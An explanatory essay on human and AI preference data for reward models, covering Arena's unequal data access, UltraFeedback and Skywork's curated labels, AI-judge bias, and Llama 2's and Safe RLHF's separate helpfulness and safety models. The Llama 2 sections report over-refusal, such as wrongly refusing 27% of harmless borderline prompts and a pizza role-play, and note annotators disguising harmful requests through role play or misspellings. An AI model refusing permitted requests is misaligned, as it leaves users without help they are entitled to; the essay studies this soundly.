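Visitors to Arena supply preferences for free, so the site needs no annotation vendor, but some companies get far more of its data than the public does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied 2 million of the site's head-to-head comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit labs such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

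Singh and colleagues based these shares on how often each provider's models appeared. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. When another firm hosts the model, the developer often has to use public releases or ask Arena for data from the model's battles, and Arena would share only 20% of those battles.

Companies that test more models also see more prompts. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they tested unreleased models themselves. Going from one model to three raised their share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest share for Reka, a smaller company,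 was 3.3%.

A company that receives prompts this way sees what people ask and what its own model answers, but it needs data shared by Arena to learn which answer the user preferred. The inequality Singh and colleagues measured is therefore mainly in access to prompts. Prompts are still useful for preference training because a company can have its own annotators compare answers to them.

To estimate how much such data help, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of the same size. It tested each version on Arena Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, where GPT-4o chose between that version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also tested each version on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

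| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. The experiment used ordinary supervised training, so it measured the value of training on material from Arena. It did not test how much a reward model would gain from the votes.

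Arena disputed several of the paper's claims. It said that any provider may test as many models as the site has room for, that larger labs simply develop more of them, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI. Arena acknowledged showing the best models more often and said this improved the experience for users. It also objected that the 112% gain came from a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result did not apply to the live site.

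Arena and the paper disagree partly because they define open models differently. Arena objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics put it at 40.9%. The paper reports 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena is right that the training experiment does not show how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard, though Singh and colleagues note that Arena Hard closely reproduces the site's rankings. In its reply, Arena did not challenge the finding that companies running their own models see all the prompts sent to those models. Giving everyone the same permission to submit models would not remove that advantage, because a university lab has fewer models to submit.

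Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every test score, limiting the number of unreleased models per company, retiring open and proprietary models at equal rates, listing all retired models, and choosing models for battles more fairly. The essay *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* recommends releasing all the data. It argues that training on the kind of task used in a test can be a legitimate way to improve a model, but questions how other developers can compete when a few have far more Arena data.

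Arena has adopted some of these ideas and now lists retired models publicly. An intermediate LMArena policy made higher-scoring models more likely to appear, but Arena's April 2026 policy makes the chances "typically uniform" for public models, with exceptions such as new and leading ones. Companies may still test several unreleased models and receive the results privately.

Public access to the data has changed less. Under the older policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but only with the names of the models, which is too little to train a reward model. Under the 2026 policy, it promises "a fraction" of the data and can share conversations with companies that test unreleased models. Only a fifth of battles have to be between two public models, so the rest could include an unreleased one.

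Lambert reports that Arena reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of launching its paid testing service for companies. Publishing all its data might now reduce the value of what Arena sells, though Arena has not given this as a reason for withholding data.

### Why did Anthropic and NVIDIA publish?

Anthropic published HH-RLHF in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and almost a year before Anthropic launched Claude. It had no chatbot of its own on the market to protect, and few companies were selling one. That timing fits the competitive explanation but does not prove it, since Anthropic may have wanted to support safety research or found this dataset easy to release.

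NVIDIA still publishes preference data in a far more competitive market. It sells the chips on which other companies train and run models, so it can benefit when those models improve. This explanation is also an inference from the company's business. NVIDIA has been less open with its more recent preference data.

For its releases, NVIDIA paid for expert labels, used a commercial vendor, obtained suitable rights to the answers and published at least part of its instructions. A large company can therefore overcome each of these obstacles when it wants to publish. A small team may lack the money or bargaining power, and Lambert's difficulties at Hugging Face are good evidence of that. For the largest labs, competition is the more plausible explanation, although they have said little about it.

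### Are old comparisons worth protecting?

A lab's preference comparisons become less valuable to it as its model changes. They should be worth even less to a rival, whose model never gave the answers being compared. If this is right, a lab could publish its comparisons a year or two after collecting them and lose little.

The argument is only partly right, because a rival can get good results from other models' answers, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer3. A lab with its own annotators could also reuse only the prompts and collect new answers.

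Old prompts seem to keep some of their value. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting very similar ones. But the mix of prompts changed considerably over longer periods. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a collection from 2023 would be a poor guide to what people ask now.

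The hackers who breached Mercor claimed to have taken four terabytes of data and allegedly offered non-exclusive access for $1 million. Kannegieter compares this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day. But buyers of stolen data cannot be sure what they will get and may face prosecution for using it, so the low price is weak evidence of what the same data would be worth to a rival that could use it legally.

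Even data with little competitive value take work to publish. Someone has to check the contracts, remove personal details and write the documentation, and the company gets little in return. A company might therefore leave an old dataset unpublished even if it has no wish to hide it.

Researchers would gain more from such a release than rivals would. Lambert points out that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the rules given to its annotators. With the Llama 2 comparisons and Meta's instructions to annotators, researchers could test whether the annotators followed the instructions and whether training on their labels made the model refuse harmless requests. The age of the data would not matter for these tests, since the Llama 2 models are still available.

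## Can AI-generated labels make up for missing human preferences?

A team that cannot get human comparisons can ask a language model to pick the better answer instead. Developers call the resulting labels AI feedback. Anthropic introduced the method for chat assistants in 2022 and combined it with human labels from the start. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic's reward model learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from human labels.

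### The UltraFeedback recipe

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, an early and widely used dataset that relies on AI feedback alone. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B, and included several sizes of the same model so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

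GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. To form preference pairs, a developer averages each answer's four scores and prefers the answer with the higher average. Four answers make six pairs, so the prompts could yield 383,802 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, presumably because it leaves out ties.

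Newer methods add checks on AI-generated labels. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes one for trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Several models score each trajectory, and the method forms some pairs whose scores differ by one point and others with a wider gap. Another model then compares the two trajectories directly, and the method keeps the pair only if this verdict matches the scores. Two people also judge a sample of the pairs. Their kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 measures how well they agreed with each other, so it is only weak evidence of how often the AI labels were right.

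### How close did GPT-4 come to human judgement?

Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human datasets. They tested both on human-labelled pairs.

| Test data | UltraFeedback only | With human datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness pairs | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
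| SHP (Reddit votes) | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI's WebGPT answers | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Adding human data to training helped on the first three tests, which come from the same datasets as that data. It made almost no difference on WebGPT, which neither model had trained on. The reward model seems to have learned from the human labels what particular groups of annotators and voters liked, but little that carried over to a new group.

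The team also had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random guessing would match a label about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed 55–58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 could substitute for a student as well as another student could.

Using the reward model in PPO raised a chat model's average win rate against older OpenAI models from 52.9% to 69.7%. But GPT-4 had supplied the training labels and also judged these comparisons, so any bias in its preferences would affect both training and evaluation. When people judged 266 of the comparisons, the average win rate was 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%. People and GPT-4 differed more on individual tests. On one of the three, the trained model's win rate was 61.0% when GPT-4 judged and 46.3% when people did, while on another it was 11 points higher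 when people judged.

GPT-4 was least reliable on reasoning questions, which included code, mathematics and logic. An expert worked out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' verdicts rather than GPT-4's.

### Skywork's 40 million pairs

By 2025, public collections held tens of millions of preference pairs, most of them written and labelled by language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI tried to find the useful ones. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources into a collection called SynPref-40M. About a third of the prompts involve code, and more than 95% of the pairs are in English.

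The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, beginning with 80,000 from Skywork's previous dataset. For each pair, language models described the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Annotators used this description to verify the label. They could search the web, question AI models and have a model run code, but had to make the final decision themselves.

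Skywork then repeated three steps over eight rounds:

1. It trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
2. For each human-verified pair, it retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly.
3. A group of AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each judgement included up to eight similar pairs with human-verified labels, as examples to follow.

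In the second step, the number of retrieved pairs k depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5.

The brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model gets wrong adds eight similar pairs, one it gets right with a probability of 0.6 adds four, and one it gets right with a probability of 0.95 adds one. The AI judges therefore mostly label the kinds of pairs on which the reward model is wrong or less confident.

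The second stage filtered the rest of the pool, which had no human labels, without new human work. Skywork trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs, then kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. About 26 million pairs remained. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of its decisions to reverse a label. For a filter built from two of Skywork's older reward models, agreement was 71% and 60%.

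Fewer than 20 human annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, or $10,000 to $70,000 in all. Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 implies a far higher cost of $5.64 per comparison. Skywork's cost was lower partly because AI models checked answers in advance and partly because the researchers labelled pairs without extra pay. Skywork also didn't commission any new prompts or answers.

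### Benchmark scores

Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on the 26 million pairs, including an experimental one that also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed. They tested the models on seven benchmarks. Two of these, PPE Preference and PPE Correctness, come from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. PPE Preference contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and PPE Correctness uses questions with known answers.

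| Reward model | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open model (70B) | 64.2 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork's earlier 8B model | 62.2 | 62.5 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | 67.6 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 77.3 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
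| Skywork V2, 8B, with reversed pairs | 79.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| Skywork's AI judges, voting together | 75.7 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 |

Both generations of the 8-billion-parameter model started from Llama 3.1, so most of the 17-point gain in average score must come from the data. The new 8B model also beat the HelpSteer3 reward models of Wang and colleagues, which started from a far larger model, on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

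Benchmark questions can leak into a training pool this large. Skywork removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, then searched for shorter overlaps and found no real contamination. It also tested the 8B model on its own unpublished human labels. The model matched 81.2% of them, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

The new reward models also produced better policies. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat tests after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning against Skywork's earlier 8B reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's chat version. A Qwen model improved from 40.0 to 52.3. AI judges score these tests, and the training prompts came from Skywork's own pool, so the size of the gains is less certain than their direction.

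### Was it the scale or the curation?

Liu and colleagues tested this on an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. They trained reward models on the pairs accumulated in each round of the first stage, filtered in different ways. The scores are benchmark averages.

| Training pairs | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
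| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding unfiltered data helped very little. Even with another 12 million unfiltered pairs, the reward model did not beat the initial one. With the full curation, about 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the collection) were enough for an 8B model to outperform the best earlier 70B model. Reversing the rejected labels also helped only when people had guided the filtering, because an AI filter alone cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that conflicts with its own prediction.

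"Human guidance" in this table includes the use of web search and AI tools as well as a person's opinion of two answers. In a separate test of the annotation method, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, but the gain may not be real, because each method was tested with a different set of pairs and that alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. Giving annotators the AI-written description of each pair raised the score to 72.1, and the full procedure, with web search and AI tools, raised it to 74.2. In another test, simple filtering by AI judges added only 0.1. People and models each added little when working alone, and most of the benefit came from people who used models to check facts and code.

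### Are the 40 million pairs public?

Skywork released the reward models, but apparently not the preference data. Its announcement links to the models, code and paper, with no separate link to the preference pairs. Readers asked for the dataset on the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and no reply appears under their requests. Skywork may have intended to release it, since the paper describes licence and attribution files for SynPref-40M. *RightDiff* (2026) still trains its reward model on Skywork's earlier 80,000 pairs, along with HelpSteer3 and other public datasets.

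The ablations suggest that the roughly 100,000 human-verified labels are the most valuable part of the data. Anyone can collect the same public sources, but outsiders would have to make these labels themselves. The shortage of public human preference data therefore persists even in a project built almost entirely on public AI-generated pairs.

### Human and AI labels compared

Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets in the same way, which allows a rough comparison of their labels.

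| Training data | Who labelled it | PPE Preference | RewardBench 2 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 65.5 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Site visitors | 69.4 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| All the datasets together | Mixed | 65.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

UltraFeedback did about as well as HelpSteer3 but needed eight times as many pairs. Training on Arena votes gave the best predictions of other Arena votes but poor results elsewhere. If the aim is to please the visitors to a site like Arena, their own votes are hard to replace, but a reward model trained only on them is weak at judging correctness and safety. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labeller.

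Using several labellers on the same pairs removes that problem. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs using different methods and counted how often the new label matched the original.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

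AI judges used alone were furthest behind people on subjective pairs. The results in the last two rows are probably too high, because the original annotators had used AI tools, which favours methods that also use them, and because the examples shown to the judges came from the same collection as the test pairs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer judge, had similar trouble with close calls. *VA-Judger* (2026), a paper on reward models for video clips with sound, tested it on 200 pairs of similar quality. It agreed with people only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers kept Gemini's labels for easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones. They still used Gemini to write the detailed scoring that the reward model learns from, but kept its text only where the verdict and the scores matched the human choice. That left 4,436 examples, fewer than half. This approach uses human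 time where the model is weakest, though a developer first has to know which pairs are hard.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

An AI judge can make the same mistake every time, whereas many of human annotators' mistakes are random and average out over a large dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the AI judge does.

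If people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, an AI judge might prefer it only 40% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability q corresponds to a score gap of log(q / (1 − q)). A reward model trained on the human labels would therefore learn a gap of +0.41 in favour of the short answer, while one trained on the judge's labels would learn −0.41. A million more AI labels would only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise, and its sign would still be wrong. A few hundred pairs labelled by both people and the judge would reveal the problem.

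Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour longer answers, certain styles, or whichever answer comes first. Skywork's researchers randomized the order of the answers, which removes the last of these biases. They also combined several judges because they had noticed strong biases in individual models. Voting helps when the judges' biases differ, but it cannot correct a shared bias towards longer answers.

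Licences also limit the use of AI-generated labels. A preference label is model output, so terms against training competing models may cover a dataset that GPT-4 or Claude labelled, even when the prompts and answers are free to use. Open-weight judges can avoid this problem if their licences allow training on their output. Skywork's group of judges included Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, alongside Claude and GPT-4o.

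AI feedback also doesn't by itself make data on-policy. UltraFeedback compares answers from models of 2023, and Skywork's pairs contain whatever answers their original creators had collected. Skywork first tried to generate new answers to the prompts but found this too expensive at its scale. For a smaller project, though, AI labels have their clearest advantage in on-policy data, because a judge can label answers from the latest policy within hours, while a contract for human labels takes weeks. A somewhat less accurate label on the policy's own answers may be more useful than a better label on another model's, but none of these studies tested this.

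### Where human labels still help

Human annotators help most when the right label depends on what people want. On PPE Preference, Skywork's best reward model scored 79.8, compared with 75.7 for the combined vote of its AI judges, but the judges did better on the two benchmarks that test correctness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Skywork's human-guided data may still miss minority preferences, because annotators followed a written guideline for each pair and skipped pairs they could not decide.

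Privacy is one such domain, because what counts as an inappropriate disclosure depends on social expectations. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects people's preferences between two answers, with notes on what each answer leaked or left out, and uses them in two ways. An AI judge can read the human notes for a prompt while it scores new answers to that prompt, or a reward model can learn from all the notes and then score answers without being given any. The judge's scores stay based on what people said, but this method needs human notes on every training prompt. The reward model can be applied to new prompts but may generalize wrongly.

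Specialist knowledge is harder to classify. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trains reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-written research hypotheses. Nobody can look up whether an untested hypothesis is promising, so expert opinion is the best label available. For answers that people can look up or test, Liu and colleagues found that AI models with search tools were faster and usually cheaper than people. They also found the models more reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code, because the annotators were often not experts in the problem.

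On the 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort made no mistakes, while Skywork's 8B reward model scored 78.6%. For code, this reverses the 2023 finding that GPT-4 was the weaker judge of reasoning. A team building a code reward model therefore has little reason to pay people to decide whether a program works. Human comparisons are more useful for judging whether the code is readable, fits the rest of a project, and does what the user had in mind.

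## What did separate helpfulness and safety reward models achieve?

Meta gave Llama 2 separate helpfulness and safety reward models because it expected a single model to struggle when the two goals conflicted. For example, detailed bomb-making instructions could count as helpful, and a refusal is safe even when it leaves a reasonable question unanswered.

### Two kinds of labels

Meta kept helpfulness and safety apart from the start by giving annotators separate guidelines for each. For helpfulness, annotators judged how well an answer met the request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and then chose the safest response. The safety guidelines covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. They also suggested ways to disguise a request, such as role play, misspellings or false premises. A good answer dealt with any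 immediate danger, explained the risks, and then gave further information if possible, so annotators were not simply rewarding refusals.

For the safety data, annotators also marked whether each answer was safe. In 18% of pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded from the safety model's training data any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

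### Training the two models

Both reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and a similar amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. According to *Llama 2*, that 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, probably because the better answer depends on qualities other than safety.

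Meta started both reward models from versions of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to the chat model's hallucinations.

Meta also changed the loss to use the strength of each preference. It subtracted a margin m from the gap between the scores:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest preferences. Suppose the annotator called the chosen answer "better", and the reward model scores it 2 and the other answer 1. Subtracting the margin of 2 changes the gap from 1 to −1 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

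The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%, or to 63.0% with margins a third as large. On the clearest pairs, the larger margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. However, they also pushed scores towards the extremes, and Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

Meta trained the safety model with an extra loss term that teaches it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. This raised its accuracy on Meta's safety pairs from 63.7% to 64.5%. It improved the detection of unsafe answers much more, raising the share that scored below 0.5 (on a 0-to-1 scale) from 73.0% to 90.4%.

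### How much accuracy did specialization add?

Meta tested both models on its own held-out pairs and on public ones.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 71.7% | 75.5% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 65.2% | 80.0% |

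On Meta's safety pairs, the safety model was only 1.7 points more accurate than the helpfulness model. An extra loss term in its training accounts for 0.8 of that, and Meta could have added the same term to a general model. Outside safety, the safety model was 3.8 to 16.6 points less accurate.

The safety model's advantage over the helpfulness model was larger than average on the pairs that matter most. When annotators called one answer significantly safer, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the safety model made a little over half as many errors. Its lead was only 0.8 points on pairs with a negligible difference. The safety model was also right 94.3% of the time when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Its average accuracy was low because pairs of those last two kinds made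 up about four fifths of the safety data.

*Llama 2* argues that training two models made the task easier, because a single model would also have to learn to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. The paper's accuracy results do not include a single reward model trained on all the data, which would test this directly. The closest substitute is the helpfulness model, which was trained on some of every kind of data. On Meta's safety pairs, it beat GPT-4 by 4.7 points, and the safety model beat the helpfulness model by less than half that margin. Training on comparisons from Meta's own annotators therefore seems to have mattered more than splitting them between two models.

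### Combining the scores

During reinforcement learning, each answer needs a single reward. Meta used a simple rule:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as safety-related, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta then converted the selected score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to log(s / (1 − s)) and rescaled the results to keep training stable and balance them against the KL penalty.

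Two answers on which the models disagree, both from *Llama 2*, show how the rule works. One answer explains how a Ponzi scheme works and how its organizers set it up. The other refuses to help someone sell cars that don't run. The paper gives the scores, and the rewards below follow from the rule, before rescaling.

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
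|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains Ponzi schemes | 0.21 | 0.98 | −1.32 | 3.89 |
| Refuses to help with the cars | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.94 | −1.39 |

The tag determines whether training encourages or discourages each answer, and the threshold can have the same effect. If the safety score for the Ponzi answer were 0.14 instead of 0.21, its reward on an untagged prompt would fall from 3.89 to −1.82. A small error in the safety score can therefore cause a large change in the reward.

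On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Meta had chosen a cautious setting that would seldom penalize a safe answer, and it relied on the tags to catch many of the unsafe answers that the threshold missed.

The rule always discards one of the two scores, so it never weighs helpfulness against safety. On a tagged prompt, it ignores the helpfulness score, so a vague refusal can earn a higher reward than a careful, useful answer. In Interconnects, Lambert called the method an "awesome technological innovation" but thought it needed work where the two scores disagreed.

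Meta also used the safety model to select training examples. To produce safer examples, it put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial prompts. This sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the original. Because this step compared only the safety scores of two answers to the same prompt, Meta did not have to weigh them against helpfulness scores.

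### More safety data, more refusals

Meta tested how safety data affected the chat model by training six versions. All six used about 900,000 helpfulness examples, but the number of safety examples ranged from zero to about 100,000. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, so the model appeared to become safer without becoming less helpful.

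The results on refusals were less favourable. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts, which sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the helpfulness prompts and 27% of the borderline ones, or about 57 of the 210. Lambert highlighted the 27% figure in Interconnects. An average over ordinary prompts would barely show the problem, because few of them resemble the borderline ones.

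In one of Meta's examples, the prompt asks the model to play a woman who has strong opinions about pizza and considers pineapple on it "an abomination", then invites her out for a slice. The version trained with a quarter of the safety data accepted, scoring 0.74 for safety and 0.91 for helpfulness. The version trained with all the safety data declined and objected to the word "abomination". It scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness, so the helpfulness model clearly rated the refusal as a bad answer. The version trained with half the safety data also accepted, but its safety score was only 0.44. If Meta had tagged this prompt as safety-related, the rule would have rewarded the refusal more than that acceptance.

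The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the number of reward models, so it cannot show whether a single reward model would have led to fewer refusals. Lambert connected the refusals to earlier work by Anthropic, which had suggested training a model to be helpful first and then harmless, because training for both at once made it evasive.

### Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm

Meta's rule uses one score and ignores the other, but *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used both and let the balance between them change during training. The Peking University researchers had crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

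The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. The ordinary preference loss could rank answers by harm but not establish where harm begins, so the cost model's loss has two more terms:

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse · C_worse) − log σ(s_better · C_better).

"Worse" means the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The extra terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. For example, the extra term for an unsafe answer adds 0.13 to the loss if the answer's cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2.

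The policy then has to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding a limit on cost:

maximize average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0.

The developer sets d, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. To train under this limit, the method has the policy maximize R − λC, where the Lagrange multiplier λ determines how heavily harm is penalized. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, but never goes below zero.

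Suppose a detailed but risky answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a cautious one has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.5, the risky answer scores higher, at 1.5 to the cautious one's 1. If too many such answers push λ up to 2, the cautious one scores higher, at 2.5 to 0. Once the policy is safe enough, λ falls again and helpfulness counts for more. The threshold in Meta's rule, by contrast, stayed at 0.15 however cautious the model became.

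Dai and colleagues first aimed to keep every answer's cost below zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the limit applies only to the average cost. Many very safe answers can therefore offset a few harmful ones.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds, collecting new preferences each time. On the paper's evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, so it had not become safe just by refusing everything. But "Safe RLHF" also added attack prompts from the second round on, so the new data may explain much of the improvement.

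A comparison with fixed weights is better evidence for the method itself. The researchers replaced λ with a constant and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and high values improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those from the adjustable λ. In another test, the researchers replaced the cost model with the score from a simple safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. Ranking answers by how harmful they are evidently gave the policy more to learn from than sorting them into safe and unsafe.

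### Separate or single labels?

Dai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the first-round answers in the usual way, with one overall preference. Workers agreed on 61.65% of these single labels, compared with 69.00% of separate helpfulness labels and 66.53% of separate safety labels. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the single ones. This is a strong argument for asking separate questions, however the developer uses the answers. To give a single overall preference, each annotator must decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and annotators will decide differently.

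Training on the single labels made the policy noticeably more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a larger dataset that has both kinds of labels for the same pairs of answers. They trained three generations of Alpaca, built on successive Llama models, and compared each with its original version. They also trained on BeaverTails, an older dataset with separate labels. Each cell gives the win rate for helpfulness, then for harmlessness.

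| Model | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, single labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8%, 83.7% | 81.4%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7%, 63.8% | 84.3%, 88.6% | 87.4%, 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 74.9%, 77.1% | 82.5%, 86.8% | 87.8%, 92.5% |

Separate labels gave better results in all six comparisons on the new data, by 3.1 to 5.9 points for helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 for harmlessness. However, the runs with separate labels also used the Lagrange multiplier, while the runs with single labels used ordinary RLHF. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the labels, from having two models, or from the changing weight. Training an ordinary reward model on a fixed mixture of the two separate labels would help distinguish these effects.

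The table also shows that the data mattered. Single labels from the new dataset beat separate labels from the old one in every case, by up to 24.8 points. The new dataset's answers came from the same three Alpaca models that the researchers then trained, so part of its advantage may come from being closer to on-policy. Its combined human and AI annotation may also have produced better labels. This suggests that a team with a limited budget should collect good comparisons of its own model's answers before deciding how many reward models to train.

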